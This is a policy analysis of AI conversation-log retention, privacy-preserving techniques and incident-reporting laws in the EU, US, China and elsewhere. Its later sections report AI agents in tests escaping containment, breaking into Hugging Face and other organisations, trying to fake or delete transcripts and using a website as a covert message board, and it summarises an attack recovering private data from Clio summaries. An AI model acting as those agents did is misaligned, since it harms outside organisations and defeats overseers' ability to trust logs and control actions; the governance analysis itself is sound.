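Privacy campaigners can fairly object that records kept crossing borders during almost all of these disputes. The Court gave governments four months to replace the first passenger agreement. Airlines kept sending data to Canada after Opinion 1/15, under older Canadian commitments. Companies switched to contracts after each *Schrems* judgment, and the new Framework took effect in time for Meta to avoid suspending its transfers. The Treasury's main interruption was the seven months without an agreement on the European SWIFT zone.

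The court cases did change the terms, however. Under Safe Harbour, Europeans had no American body to complain to about surveillance. Under the next agreement they could complain to an ombudsperson without binding powers, and under the current one they can go to a review court that can give the intelligence agencies orders. It is unclear whether these protections will last, because they depend on the government whose agencies want the data.

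In January 2025 the White House demanded the resignations of the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog for counterterrorism programs. In March President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter. Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risk* quotes Berin Szóka, head of the think tank TechFreedom, who thought that both bodies' loss of independence would probably doom the Framework. The oversight board also matters for SWIFT data because it reviewed the Treasury's program in 2020 and recommended clearer written guidance and stronger privacy staff.

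The SWIFT agreement is less exposed to such changes because Europol can refuse a request while the data are still in Europe. The overseers in Washington have more detailed information about each search, but they work in the Treasury and need its cooperation. A similar arrangement for AI logs would be stronger if an independent body in the exporting country checked each request first and did not benefit from the results.

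European governments could also plan for political change in the receiving country. In October 2026 the Netherlands wanted the EU's agreements on sharing police data to end after a "regime change" in a partner country, according to Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after 'regime change'* (2026). A termination clause like this could stop new transfers, but it would rely on the new government to delete the records it already had.

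## Technical ways to keep evidence with less personal data

Termination clauses matter less if companies store and send less personal data. Several techniques let them do this while keeping some evidence of what an AI system did, although an investigator may later need the data they removed.

### Replacing names with codes

A provider pseudonymises a log by replacing each user's name, email address and account number with a code such as "user 73104". It stores the table that links codes to accounts, known as the key, in a separate system that only a few people can open. Engineers can then study the coded log, and someone with the key can still trace a conversation to its author if a court orders it.

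The provider has to decide how long each code lasts. If the Munich user keeps the same code for a year, an investigator can trace a fraud across many conversations, but those conversations may together reveal who the user is. Changing the code every day makes the user harder to identify but also hides more of the fraud.

The main weakness is that the text itself can identify its author. Suppose user 73104 writes, "I'm the only vet in my village and I've started taking the horses' painkillers." A neighbour could recognise the author even if the account number were removed. Software can delete names and addresses, but it can't reliably spot every revealing combination of details. OpenAI warned that people might be traceable in the de-identified sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The provider could also remove the job and the village, but if the chatbot gave the vet bad advice about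 doses, an investigator may need to know that the user was a vet.

### When a coded log is personal data

The leading European case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (*EDPS v SRB*), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of Spain's Banco Popular in 2017. It then invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation, and sent 1,104 comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment had a random code, which only the Board could link to a name. Some commenters complained that the Board had not told them their comments would go to Deloitte.

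The Court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who has them. The comments were personal data for the Board because it had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as comparing the comments with other information. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it doesn't have to be zero.

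The Board still had to tell commenters who the recipients of their comments would be. According to the Court's press release, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), that duty depends on whether the data are personal for the organisation collecting them at the time of collection. The case arose under the data protection law for EU institutions, but courts interpret that law and the GDPR the same way where their provisions match.

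Suppose OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary sends a coded log to a university in Canada and keeps the key. The log is still personal data for the subsidiary, which must respect deletion requests and storage limits and tell users about this kind of recipient. The university could argue that it holds no personal data, but its argument would be weaker than Deloitte's because a year of someone's chatbot conversations is much more revealing than the comments Deloitte received. Those comments answered seven questions on a form with limited space, and the Board filtered them and removed duplicates before sending them.

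EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the European Data Protection Board, would make the argument harder still in several situations:

- If the recipient works on the provider's behalf, as a hired forensic firm does, the data are personal for the recipient whenever they are personal for the provider.
- A promise in a contract not to identify anyone is not equivalent to a legal ban on doing so.
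- If the law gives the recipient a way to obtain the identifying information, that counts as a means it is reasonably likely to use.
- If the recipient is likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people, the data are personal for that transfer too.

The third point is especially important for regulators, because a regulator that can order the provider to hand over the key would usually be receiving personal data, even if it never intends to use that power. The draft may still change. Its public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that helped lead the drafting.

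The European Commission also proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data so that it would depend on whether each organisation can identify the person. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supported the change as a way to write the Court's approach into law. EDPB and EDPS (2026), which had argued for a broader definition in court, objected that the proposal was inconsistent with the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the definition. The member states' compromise text dropped the proposed change, according to EDRi (2026).

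Replacing names and other identifiers with codes helps less with laws that have aims other than privacy. For example, the American rule on bulk sensitive data and Article 36 of China's Data Security Law also cover coded records.

### Keeping flagged chats longer than ordinary ones

A provider can also delete most conversations quickly and keep only those its safety systems flag. Consider a hypothetical provider with one million conversations a day, of which its classifiers flag 0.5%, or 5,000. It deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days and flagged ones after two years. Once this scheme has run for two years, the provider holds:

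- 995,000 × 30 = 29.85 million ordinary conversations
- 5,000 × 730 = 3.65 million flagged conversations

That makes 33.5 million in total. If the provider kept everything for 180 days, it would hold 180 million, more than five times as many. But it would delete flagged conversations much sooner, so each scheme preserves some evidence that the other loses:

| Incident | 30 days, or two years if flagged | Everything for 180 days |
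|---|---|---|
| A user reports a dangerous answer after 20 days; no flag | Kept | Kept |
| A fraud victim discovers the crime after four months; no flag | Deleted | Kept |
| A user commits an attack eight months after a flagged conversation | Kept | Deleted |
| A company learns after seven months that someone has been manipulating its AI agent; no flag | Deleted | Deleted |

The third case resembles the Tumbler Ridge attack. The fourth is a particular problem for agents that store information between tasks, because an attacker can corrupt that memory a little at a time. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warns that the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices the corruption. It recommends that incident records show what an agent read from its memory and wrote to it.

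The two-period scheme depends on how well the flags work. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers looked for types of conversation that its classifiers were missing. The classifiers had flagged 60% of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% of a group of unconstrained role-playing conversations on sensitive themes. At the second rate, 690 of every 1,000 such conversations would be deleted after 30 days. The average flagging rate was probably higher, because the researchers were looking for types that the classifiers handled badly.

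People often notice problems that automated systems miss. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents. That study covered operational incidents, so the share could be quite different for harmful conversations. But a classifier is especially unlikely to flag an answer that looks harmless at the time, such as a plausible but wrong dose of medicine.

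The provider could fill part of the gap by keeping a random 1% of ordinary conversations for 180 days. This would add only about 1.5 million conversations and help investigators estimate how common a fault was. It would rarely help a particular victim, because the provider would still delete the other 99% after the first month.

The two-period scheme is easier to defend under the GDPR than keeping everything for 180 days, because the provider can give a separate reason for each period. The scheme would not satisfy a foreign law that requires providers to keep the full text of every conversation for more than 30 days.

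### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic studies how people use Claude with a tool called Clio, which produces summaries so that analysts don't have to read the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model describes each conversation in general terms, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few users or conversations.
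3. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

An analyst might learn from a summary that many people ask for help with job applications, but cannot recover one applicant's conversation from it. Investigators who need that conversation still depend on the original log.

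Clio works well for common patterns. In a test, it assigned 94% of almost 20,000 artificial conversations to the right broad category. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. The 2024 version also did not support analysis by location, so a German regulator could not have used it to see what was happening in Germany.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it omits the minimum group size and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can link the results to accounts. Anthropic found a network of automated accounts generating search-engine keywords this way, although no single conversation broke the rules. This is useful for safety, but the people in those results have much less privacy than those in the published summaries.

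In 2026, Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR run studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each studied about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic, the pilot included no data from business or API customers, and company staff reviewed every group summary before sharing it. Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit, in which the auditors failed to identify any users.

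In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered private details from up to 65% of artificial medical conversations. They argue that Anthropic's audit did not rule out their attack because it assumed a less capable attacker. The test does not show how often the attack would work on Anthropic's own system. It still matters legally because, under the European Data Protection Board's draft, even aggregate data can be personal if someone can use them to learn about an identifiable person. A provider therefore can't assume that summaries fall outside the GDPR just because they describe groups.

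### Fingerprints that reveal changes

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always produces the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma produces a different one. A provider can calculate a fingerprint for each log and immediately deposit it with an outside body. If the provider later hands over the log, an investigator can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether it matches the deposited one.

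*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes this for AI agents but does not test the design. The proposal responds to a 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal security tests broke into outside systems, including some belonging to the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators found attempts to fake, edit or delete the transcripts. Fingerprints stored outside the agents' reach would have made later changes easier to detect.

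A matching fingerprint shows that the log existed by the time the provider lodged the fingerprint, and that nobody has changed the log since. It does not show that the log is accurate. If an agent falsifies a record before the provider calculates the fingerprint, the false record will still pass the check. A match also does not show that the log is complete, although the provider can make gaps visible by numbering the records and including the previous record's fingerprint in each new one.

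Fingerprints could help settle disputes like the one over whether OpenAI replaced conversations in the ChatGPT sample. If OpenAI had lodged fingerprints when the news organisations made their selection, the court could check this fairly easily.

But a fingerprint cannot restore a deleted log. If the operators in Frankfurt and Singapore had lodged fingerprints of their payment fraud logs and then deleted the logs, German police could learn from the fingerprints only that some record had once existed. So a company can't satisfy a retention duty or a disclosure order with fingerprints alone.

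Fingerprints can also reveal short messages. Someone who suspects that a user typed "Am I pregnant?" can calculate the fingerprint of that question and look for a match. The provider can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before calculating its fingerprint, keeping the number secret, and deleting it along with the log.

### Splitting a key between two countries

A provider can encrypt a log and split the decryption key between holders in two countries. Suppose the key is 4821. The provider gives a German authority a random number, 7350. It then gives an American authority 7471, chosen so that the two numbers add up to 14821, which is the key with an extra 1 in front. Neither authority can learn anything about the key from its own number alone. Real keys are far longer but can be split in the same way.

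The provider must then delete its own copy of the key, or a court could demand it. After that, only the two authorities together can open the log. Neither an American nor a German court could get the Munich user's conversation without the other country's cooperation.

This gives both countries a veto. If they disagree, the provider no longer has to choose between handing over a readable log and withholding it, but one country goes without the evidence. A judge may have little sympathy for a company that chose this arrangement, as the Nuctech case suggests. If either holder loses its part of the key, nobody can read the log. The provider could instead split the key into three parts, any two of which can open the log, and give the third to a neutral body. That protects against the loss of one part, but it also lets two holders open the log over the third's objection.

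Splitting the key protects only conversations that the provider has already encrypted. The provider can usually read new messages while it answers them, so a court could order it to start keeping readable copies, much as Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve future chats.

The encrypted log would probably remain personal data. Under the European Data Protection Board's draft, people can be identifiable even if different organisations hold the information or methods needed to identify them, as long as those organisations are reasonably likely to combine what they hold. The two authorities hold their parts so that they can combine them when both agree. The provider would still need a lawful reason to keep the log and a date for deleting it.

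### Analysis inside a sealed environment

A sealed computing environment, often called a trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer's processor. The chip decrypts encrypted data there and a program analyses them, but even the computer's owner cannot look inside. Before anyone supplies the decryption key, the chip issues a signed statement showing which program it has loaded, a process called remote attestation.

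Suppose a Canadian regulator wants to know how often a chatbot recommended lethal drug doses to German users. The regulator and the provider agree on a program that counts such answers for each model version. The program runs in Frankfurt and releases only the totals. Both know that the provider ran the agreed program and that the regulator will not see any conversations.

The regulator still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws that expose data in supposedly sealed environments. Attestation also doesn't show whether the provider supplied all the logs, but the program could check them against fingerprints lodged earlier and report any missing logs.

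Totals can expose people too. If the regulator asks how many vets in one village discussed painkillers, and the answer is one, the regulator has learned something about a particular person. The program can withhold totals for small groups, but that would also hide rare failures. And it can produce only the totals that somebody thought to request, so an investigator who doesn't know why the chatbot recommends lethal doses may have to read the conversations.

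The GDPR requires the provider to have a legal basis for running the analysis, because the program processes personal data in Germany. If the totals are truly anonymous, the provider can send them to Canada without applying the GDPR's export rules. If the logs were in Hangzhou, the provider might need Chinese approval under Article 36 even to tell the regulator that the program had found 25 lethal answers.

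## When an AI incident must be reported, and to whom

Incident-reporting laws require companies to tell regulators when something goes wrong. Otherwise, a regulator would ask how many lethal answers a chatbot gave only if it already suspected a problem. The EU and California already have such laws for advanced AI models, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The laws define a reportable incident so differently that a company may have to report a break-in by its model to the EU but not to anyone in the United States.

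### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which are failures of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this definition leaves out near misses.

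Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. If a hiring tool rejects applicants because of their ethnic origin, for example, its provider must report this within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. Until the provider has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

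It is unclear whether Article 73 has any practical effect yet. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the law that delayed the logging duties and the rules that classify high-risk systems did not delay Article 73 (Council of the EU, 2026). But a provider could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules start to apply in December 2027.

Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets specific deadlines for the companies that have signed it. They have two days to report an incident involving critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for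 other serious harm. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence and the company's response. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that produced them, so the company will need its logs. The company must keep its documentation of the incident for at least five years.

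The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not list them. A breach that exposes personal data could count as a violation of rules protecting fundamental rights, and one that destroys files could count as serious harm to property. A breach that does neither might not be a serious incident.

### California, New York and China

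California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report four types of critical safety incident:

- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's parameters without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
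- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will, through certain routes such as a cyberattack, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The deception category requires no actual harm, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

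The developer has 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 15-day report is much shorter than the European one. It contains the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description and a statement of whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

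New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier version required 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final version adopts California's definition. New York's deadline differs from California's, giving developers 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

China has no comparable law for advanced AI models, but its general rules on cybersecurity incidents have applied since November 2025. Most companies that run networks in mainland China must report a large enough incident to the provincial cyberspace authority within four hours, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident is large enough if it leaks the personal information of more than a million people or directly causes a loss of more than 5 million yuan. The rules cover damage to networks and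 data, so a chatbot that gave lethal medical advice while working normally would not trigger them.

| Law | In force | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026, but perhaps without effect until December 2027 | National authority | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
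| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | November 2025 | Usually the provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

### Countries that borrow an older channel

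Most other countries have much weaker rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 countries, leaving out the United States and China. It identifies 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting serious AI incidents. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates had none. France and Germany had only the EU's provisions.

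In the study, a reporting duty counts as enforceable only if it names a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Only three of the 27 provisions state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law, and the third is a Brazilian rule that covers generative AI in the courts. Outside the EU, none of the countries studied has a binding rule in force that requires AI providers to report serious incidents.

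Several countries instead send AI incidents through channels they built for something else:

- **Financial supervision.** South Korea's guidelines ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident could threaten the wider financial system. They are voluntary. The country's main AI law, which does bind model developers, contains no duty to report incidents.
- **Money laundering.** Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other institutions to file a report if the use of generative AI or deepfakes makes them suspicious.
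- **Cybersecurity.** India's CERT-In counts AI-assisted exploitation among the events that organisations must report within six hours.

Israel's privacy rules provide another way to report AI incidents. Using existing reporting rules has an advantage, because the regulator already knows the companies and usually has power over them. But these rules cover only the events they were written for unless someone changes them, as Israel and India have done. An AI failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however much harm it does.

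Indian policy documents separate some AI reporting from punishment so that companies will be more candid. This is reasonable for minor failures, which a regulator might never discover on its own. It is riskier for serious ones, because a company that faces no penalty for silence may stay silent to avoid bad publicity.

Schwab and colleagues also found that no jurisdiction in their sample has a body responsible for combining reports from different companies. If five providers each notice a few lethal answers about the same medicine, each may report only its own. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

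### One break-in, many laws

Suppose a US provider has signed the EU code and sells an AI agent around the world. On 1 March 2027, while working for a customer, the agent breaks into a German cloud-storage company and copies the account details of 60,000 people in Germany, India, Canada and California. Nobody is injured. The provider and the storage company both discover the breach at noon and know that the agent did it.

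| Law | Who must report | By when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Nobody, because the agent is not a high-risk system | |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | AI provider, to the AI Office | 6 March |
| EU cybersecurity directive, NIS2 | Storage company, if the incident is significant | Noon on 2 March for an early warning |
| GDPR | Storage company, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk | Noon on 4 March |
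| India, CERT-In | Storage company, if the Indian rules cover it | 6 p.m. on 1 March |
| Canada's federal privacy law | Storage company, if there is a real risk of significant harm | As soon as feasible |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Probably nobody | |
| China, cybersecurity incident rules | Nobody, because no network in China is involved | |

The American laws on AI models do not require a report because the agent injured nobody and caused far less than a catastrophe. If it had also deceived the provider to avoid detection, and this had materially increased catastrophic risk, the provider would have to report to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March.

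The victim files most of these reports. In a real case, the storage company might see only that an intruder had used a stolen password, so it would not mention AI in its reports. Only the provider's logs would show that an agent had taken the password and what instructions it had received. The only report that must explain the model's role goes to the AI Office, so Indian and Canadian officials may never see it.

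The provider's deadline also depends on when it learns that the model was involved, which gives it a reason not to investigate thoroughly. The code partly counters this by requiring companies to check police reports, the media and incident databases. But if the storage company traced the break-in to the agent only after the provider had deleted its logs, the provider could no longer explain much, even if it reported promptly.

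### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when the models escaped the test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI told both the public and the AI Office about the incident, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026). METR later published an investigation of the incident.

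The duty in Article 55 already applied at the time, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August, when its formal powers over general-purpose models began (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure is encouraging, but it shows little about how companies will behave when a report could lead to a fine.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests (Fortune (2026)). By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The European Commission said on 31 July that it was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). There appears to be no public information on whether Anthropic also filed a formal incident report.

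A third case became public only because independent security researchers published it in September. They said that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

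Euractiv infers that OpenAI may read the duty to report serious incidents narrowly, and that reading may well be correct. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is right, nothing serious happened. If the researchers are right but the attempt failed, the event was a near miss, which the Act does not require companies to report. Under the code, a near miss could still lead a company to update the safety documents it gives the AI Office, but only if the company itself concludes that the event materially undermines its case that the model is safe enough.

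California's law might instead have covered the Hugging Face incident because the attempts to tamper with transcripts could count as deceiving the developer. The exception for tests might not apply, since the test was designed to measure hacking and not deception. Even then, OpenAI would have had to report the incident only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. California exempts these reports from its public records law, and the summaries the state must publish from 2027 will be anonymised.

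The AI Office can ask companies for information without waiting for them to report. In August it sent requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, which Borak (2026) describes as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Companies face the same fines for incomplete or misleading answers as for ignoring a request (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

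OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Information requests can cover events below the threshold for a serious incident. They work less well for events nobody outside the company has heard of, as would have been the case with RubyGems without the researchers.

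### Does the Act cover a model under test?

Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's break-ins happened during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to testing. The argument that it doesn't rests mainly on the Act's wording. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Its Article 2, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, concludes that the Act's duties may not apply to unreleased models even if they pose systemic risks. Lawyers cited by Constantin also think the research exemption covers testing.

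The opposite reading is that a company already selling a model remains responsible for it when testing another version. The code requires incident reporting "along the entire model lifecycle", and its definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. Under a recital of the Act, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret it, the duties should not apply to purely internal use if people's rights are unaffected, but a model that breaks into another company and reads its customers' data does affect people's rights. Herbosch considers the Hugging Face incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

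The second reading is convincing for a released model that the company tests with weaker safeguards. It is less convincing for an entirely new, unreleased model, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act and a recital cannot override its definitions. The same break-in might therefore be reportable if the agent ran on a released model, but not if it ran on an unreleased one. That makes little sense as safety policy, since the newer model is likely to be more dangerous. The AI Office has asked companies how they contain their models, which suggests that it considers testing relevant to its work, but no court appears to have decided this question.

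California's law avoids this problem because it expressly covers internal use. But its thresholds for harm are so high that it would still not cover most break-ins that injure nobody. The EU's threshold is lower, but it is less clear which models its rules cover.

### Duplicate reports and contradictory duties

Where these laws overlap, they mostly require duplicate reports. In the cloud-storage example, the two companies can send every required report without breaking any law, but they have to describe one event on several forms within a few days, when they may not yet know the cause. The OECD has published a common reporting format that could reduce this work.

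Legislators can also remove the need for duplicate reports. Under Article 73, providers of medical devices and some other systems with equivalent EU reporting duties need to report only breaches of fundamental rights. There is no similar exception for incidents reported to California or India.

Reporting the same incident to more than one regulator can also create legal risks. If a company blames a stolen password in one report and its own AI agent in a later one, a plaintiff may accuse it of lying. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That assurance does not bind an American court, where a plaintiff could request the report in discovery.

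Contradictions are rarer and arise mainly from what a report must contain. The final report to the AI Office must describe the inputs behind the incident, which in the cloud-storage example include the customer's prompts. If the Stored Communications Act covers the agent, it may forbid the US provider from giving those prompts to a foreign authority without the customer's consent. The code lets companies redact a report to comply with "other Union law", but has no provision for American or Chinese law.

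The provider could ask the customer for consent, or describe the agent's behavior without revealing the prompts. If the customer refused and the AI Office insisted on the prompts, the provider could not meet both duties. California's short report would not create this problem, because it can explain what happened without including anyone's conversation. An internal test would not create it either, because it normally has no customer.

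A Chinese provider could face conflicting obligations sooner. Suppose the agent's developer is in Hangzhou and has signed the EU code. It has five days to explain the chain of events to the AI Office, but it may need approval under Article 36 of China's Data Security Law to send data from its logs, and approval could take longer than five days. The code allows gaps in a first report if the company does not yet have the information, but here the company would have the information and lack permission to send it. It could still report what its European staff know and explain the delay. It would be unable to comply with both sets of rules if China refused permission and the AI Office would not accept the report without the missing data.

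China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities also forbid giving details of an undisclosed flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the agent entered through such a flaw, a full account of the break-in would reveal the flaw to the AI Office. The developer could at first report only that the agent had exploited a software flaw, warn the maker, and send the AI Office the technical details once the maker had published a fix.

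## A common incident report that several countries could accept

Many of these contradictions arise because a single report contains both facts that any government could see and prompts, names and security flaws that some laws protect. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and financial contracts have faced the same problem, and all three have ways to share the facts without sending the protected material.

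### Aircraft accidents and near misses

Suppose an American-built aircraft, registered in Ireland and flown by a German airline, crashes in Canada. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, makes Canada responsible for the investigation because the crash happened there. Ireland, Germany and the United States may each appoint a representative, who can examine the wreckage, see the evidence and attend the reading of the flight recorders. A country whose citizens died may send an expert, who has narrower rights.

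Under Annex 13, investigations aim only to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The annex therefore restricts the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and medical information. Investigators hold this material and publish only what is relevant to their analysis. A court should get the rest only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations.

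The investigators are supposed to publish a final report, within a year if possible. But in 2023 the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, found that fewer than half of the accident investigations from the previous five years had produced a report that met the treaty's requirements.

Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 covers less serious events, such as near collisions. Pilots, engineers and air traffic controllers must report certain events within 72 hours and may report others voluntarily. Their employer passes the report to the national authority, which shares it through a European database. National databases must not contain the names or addresses of individuals, so usually only a few safety staff at the employer know who was involved. Authorities must not punish unintentional breaches that they learn about only through a report. This protection does not cover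 wilful misconduct, and national criminal law still applies.

Pustozerova and colleagues cite the Regulation as proof that a duty to report can coexist with lenient treatment of the person reporting. The Regulation is weaker evidence that people report everything, because nobody can count the near collisions that pilots didn't report. A rise in reports could mean that pilots are more candid or that flying has become more dangerous.

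### Side effects of medicines

When a patient in Munich has a serious reaction to a medicine, the doctor or patient can report it to the regulator or the manufacturer. A valid report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected medicine and a suspected reaction. The patient's initials, age or sex can be enough to show that the patient is real. In E2B, the international electronic format for these reports, the sender can mark a field as masked, so the recipient knows the sender has the information but cannot share it.

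The doctor keeps the medical record and can answer further questions. National centres in more than 150 countries, including China, can send reports without patients' names to a World Health Organization database run from Uppsala, Sweden. Leaving out names makes it harder to notice that a doctor and a manufacturer have both reported the same case.

The system for reporting drug side effects can detect very rare problems. In early 2021, reports from several European countries linked AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine to unusual blood clots, and the EU's regulator listed them as a possible side effect that April. But most side effects go unreported. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

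A system with so many gaps can still detect a common fault. If a medicine harms 100 people and each case has a 6% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that none reaches it is about one in 500. If the medicine harms one person, that chance is 94%. Patchy reporting would therefore be better at detecting a chatbot that gives many people the wrong dose than an AI agent that breaks into one company.

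### Derivatives with masked names

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments required banks to report privately negotiated derivatives to central databases so that regulators could see who was exposed to whom. But some countries' secrecy laws prohibited banks from naming their clients to a foreign database. A bank with a client in one of these countries had to break either the reporting rule or the secrecy law.

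From December 2012, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) let banks mask a client's name in reports if they reasonably believed that foreign law forbade them to disclose it. The CFTC's *Further Extension of Conditional Masking No-Action Relief* (2017) explains that each masked client needs its own permanent code. At least one firm had written "name withheld" instead, which the CFTC rejected because it could not tell which masked clients were large or whether any were trading suspiciously. The bank keeps the name and must add it to its earlier reports once the foreign ban ends.

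The CFTC originally also required firms to get written confirmation of each ban from the foreign authority. Eight jurisdictions, including China, India and South Korea, never responded, and the CFTC dropped the requirement in 2017.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and the EU, wanted masking to be temporary. It cannot bind its members, so it set deadlines and published their progress. Members were to remove legal barriers by June 2018 and stop masking new trades by the end of that year. According to the FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018), 22 of the 25 members had dealt with the barriers. Some did so by letting clients give standing consent, which covers all future trades.

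By 2018, trades reported with masked names were typically 5% or less of the total in the countries that supplied figures. These figures may be too low. The EU, which does not allow masking, had reported a rate of zero, but banks told the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that they also masked names in reports required by EU law, because of secrecy rules in 54 jurisdictions.

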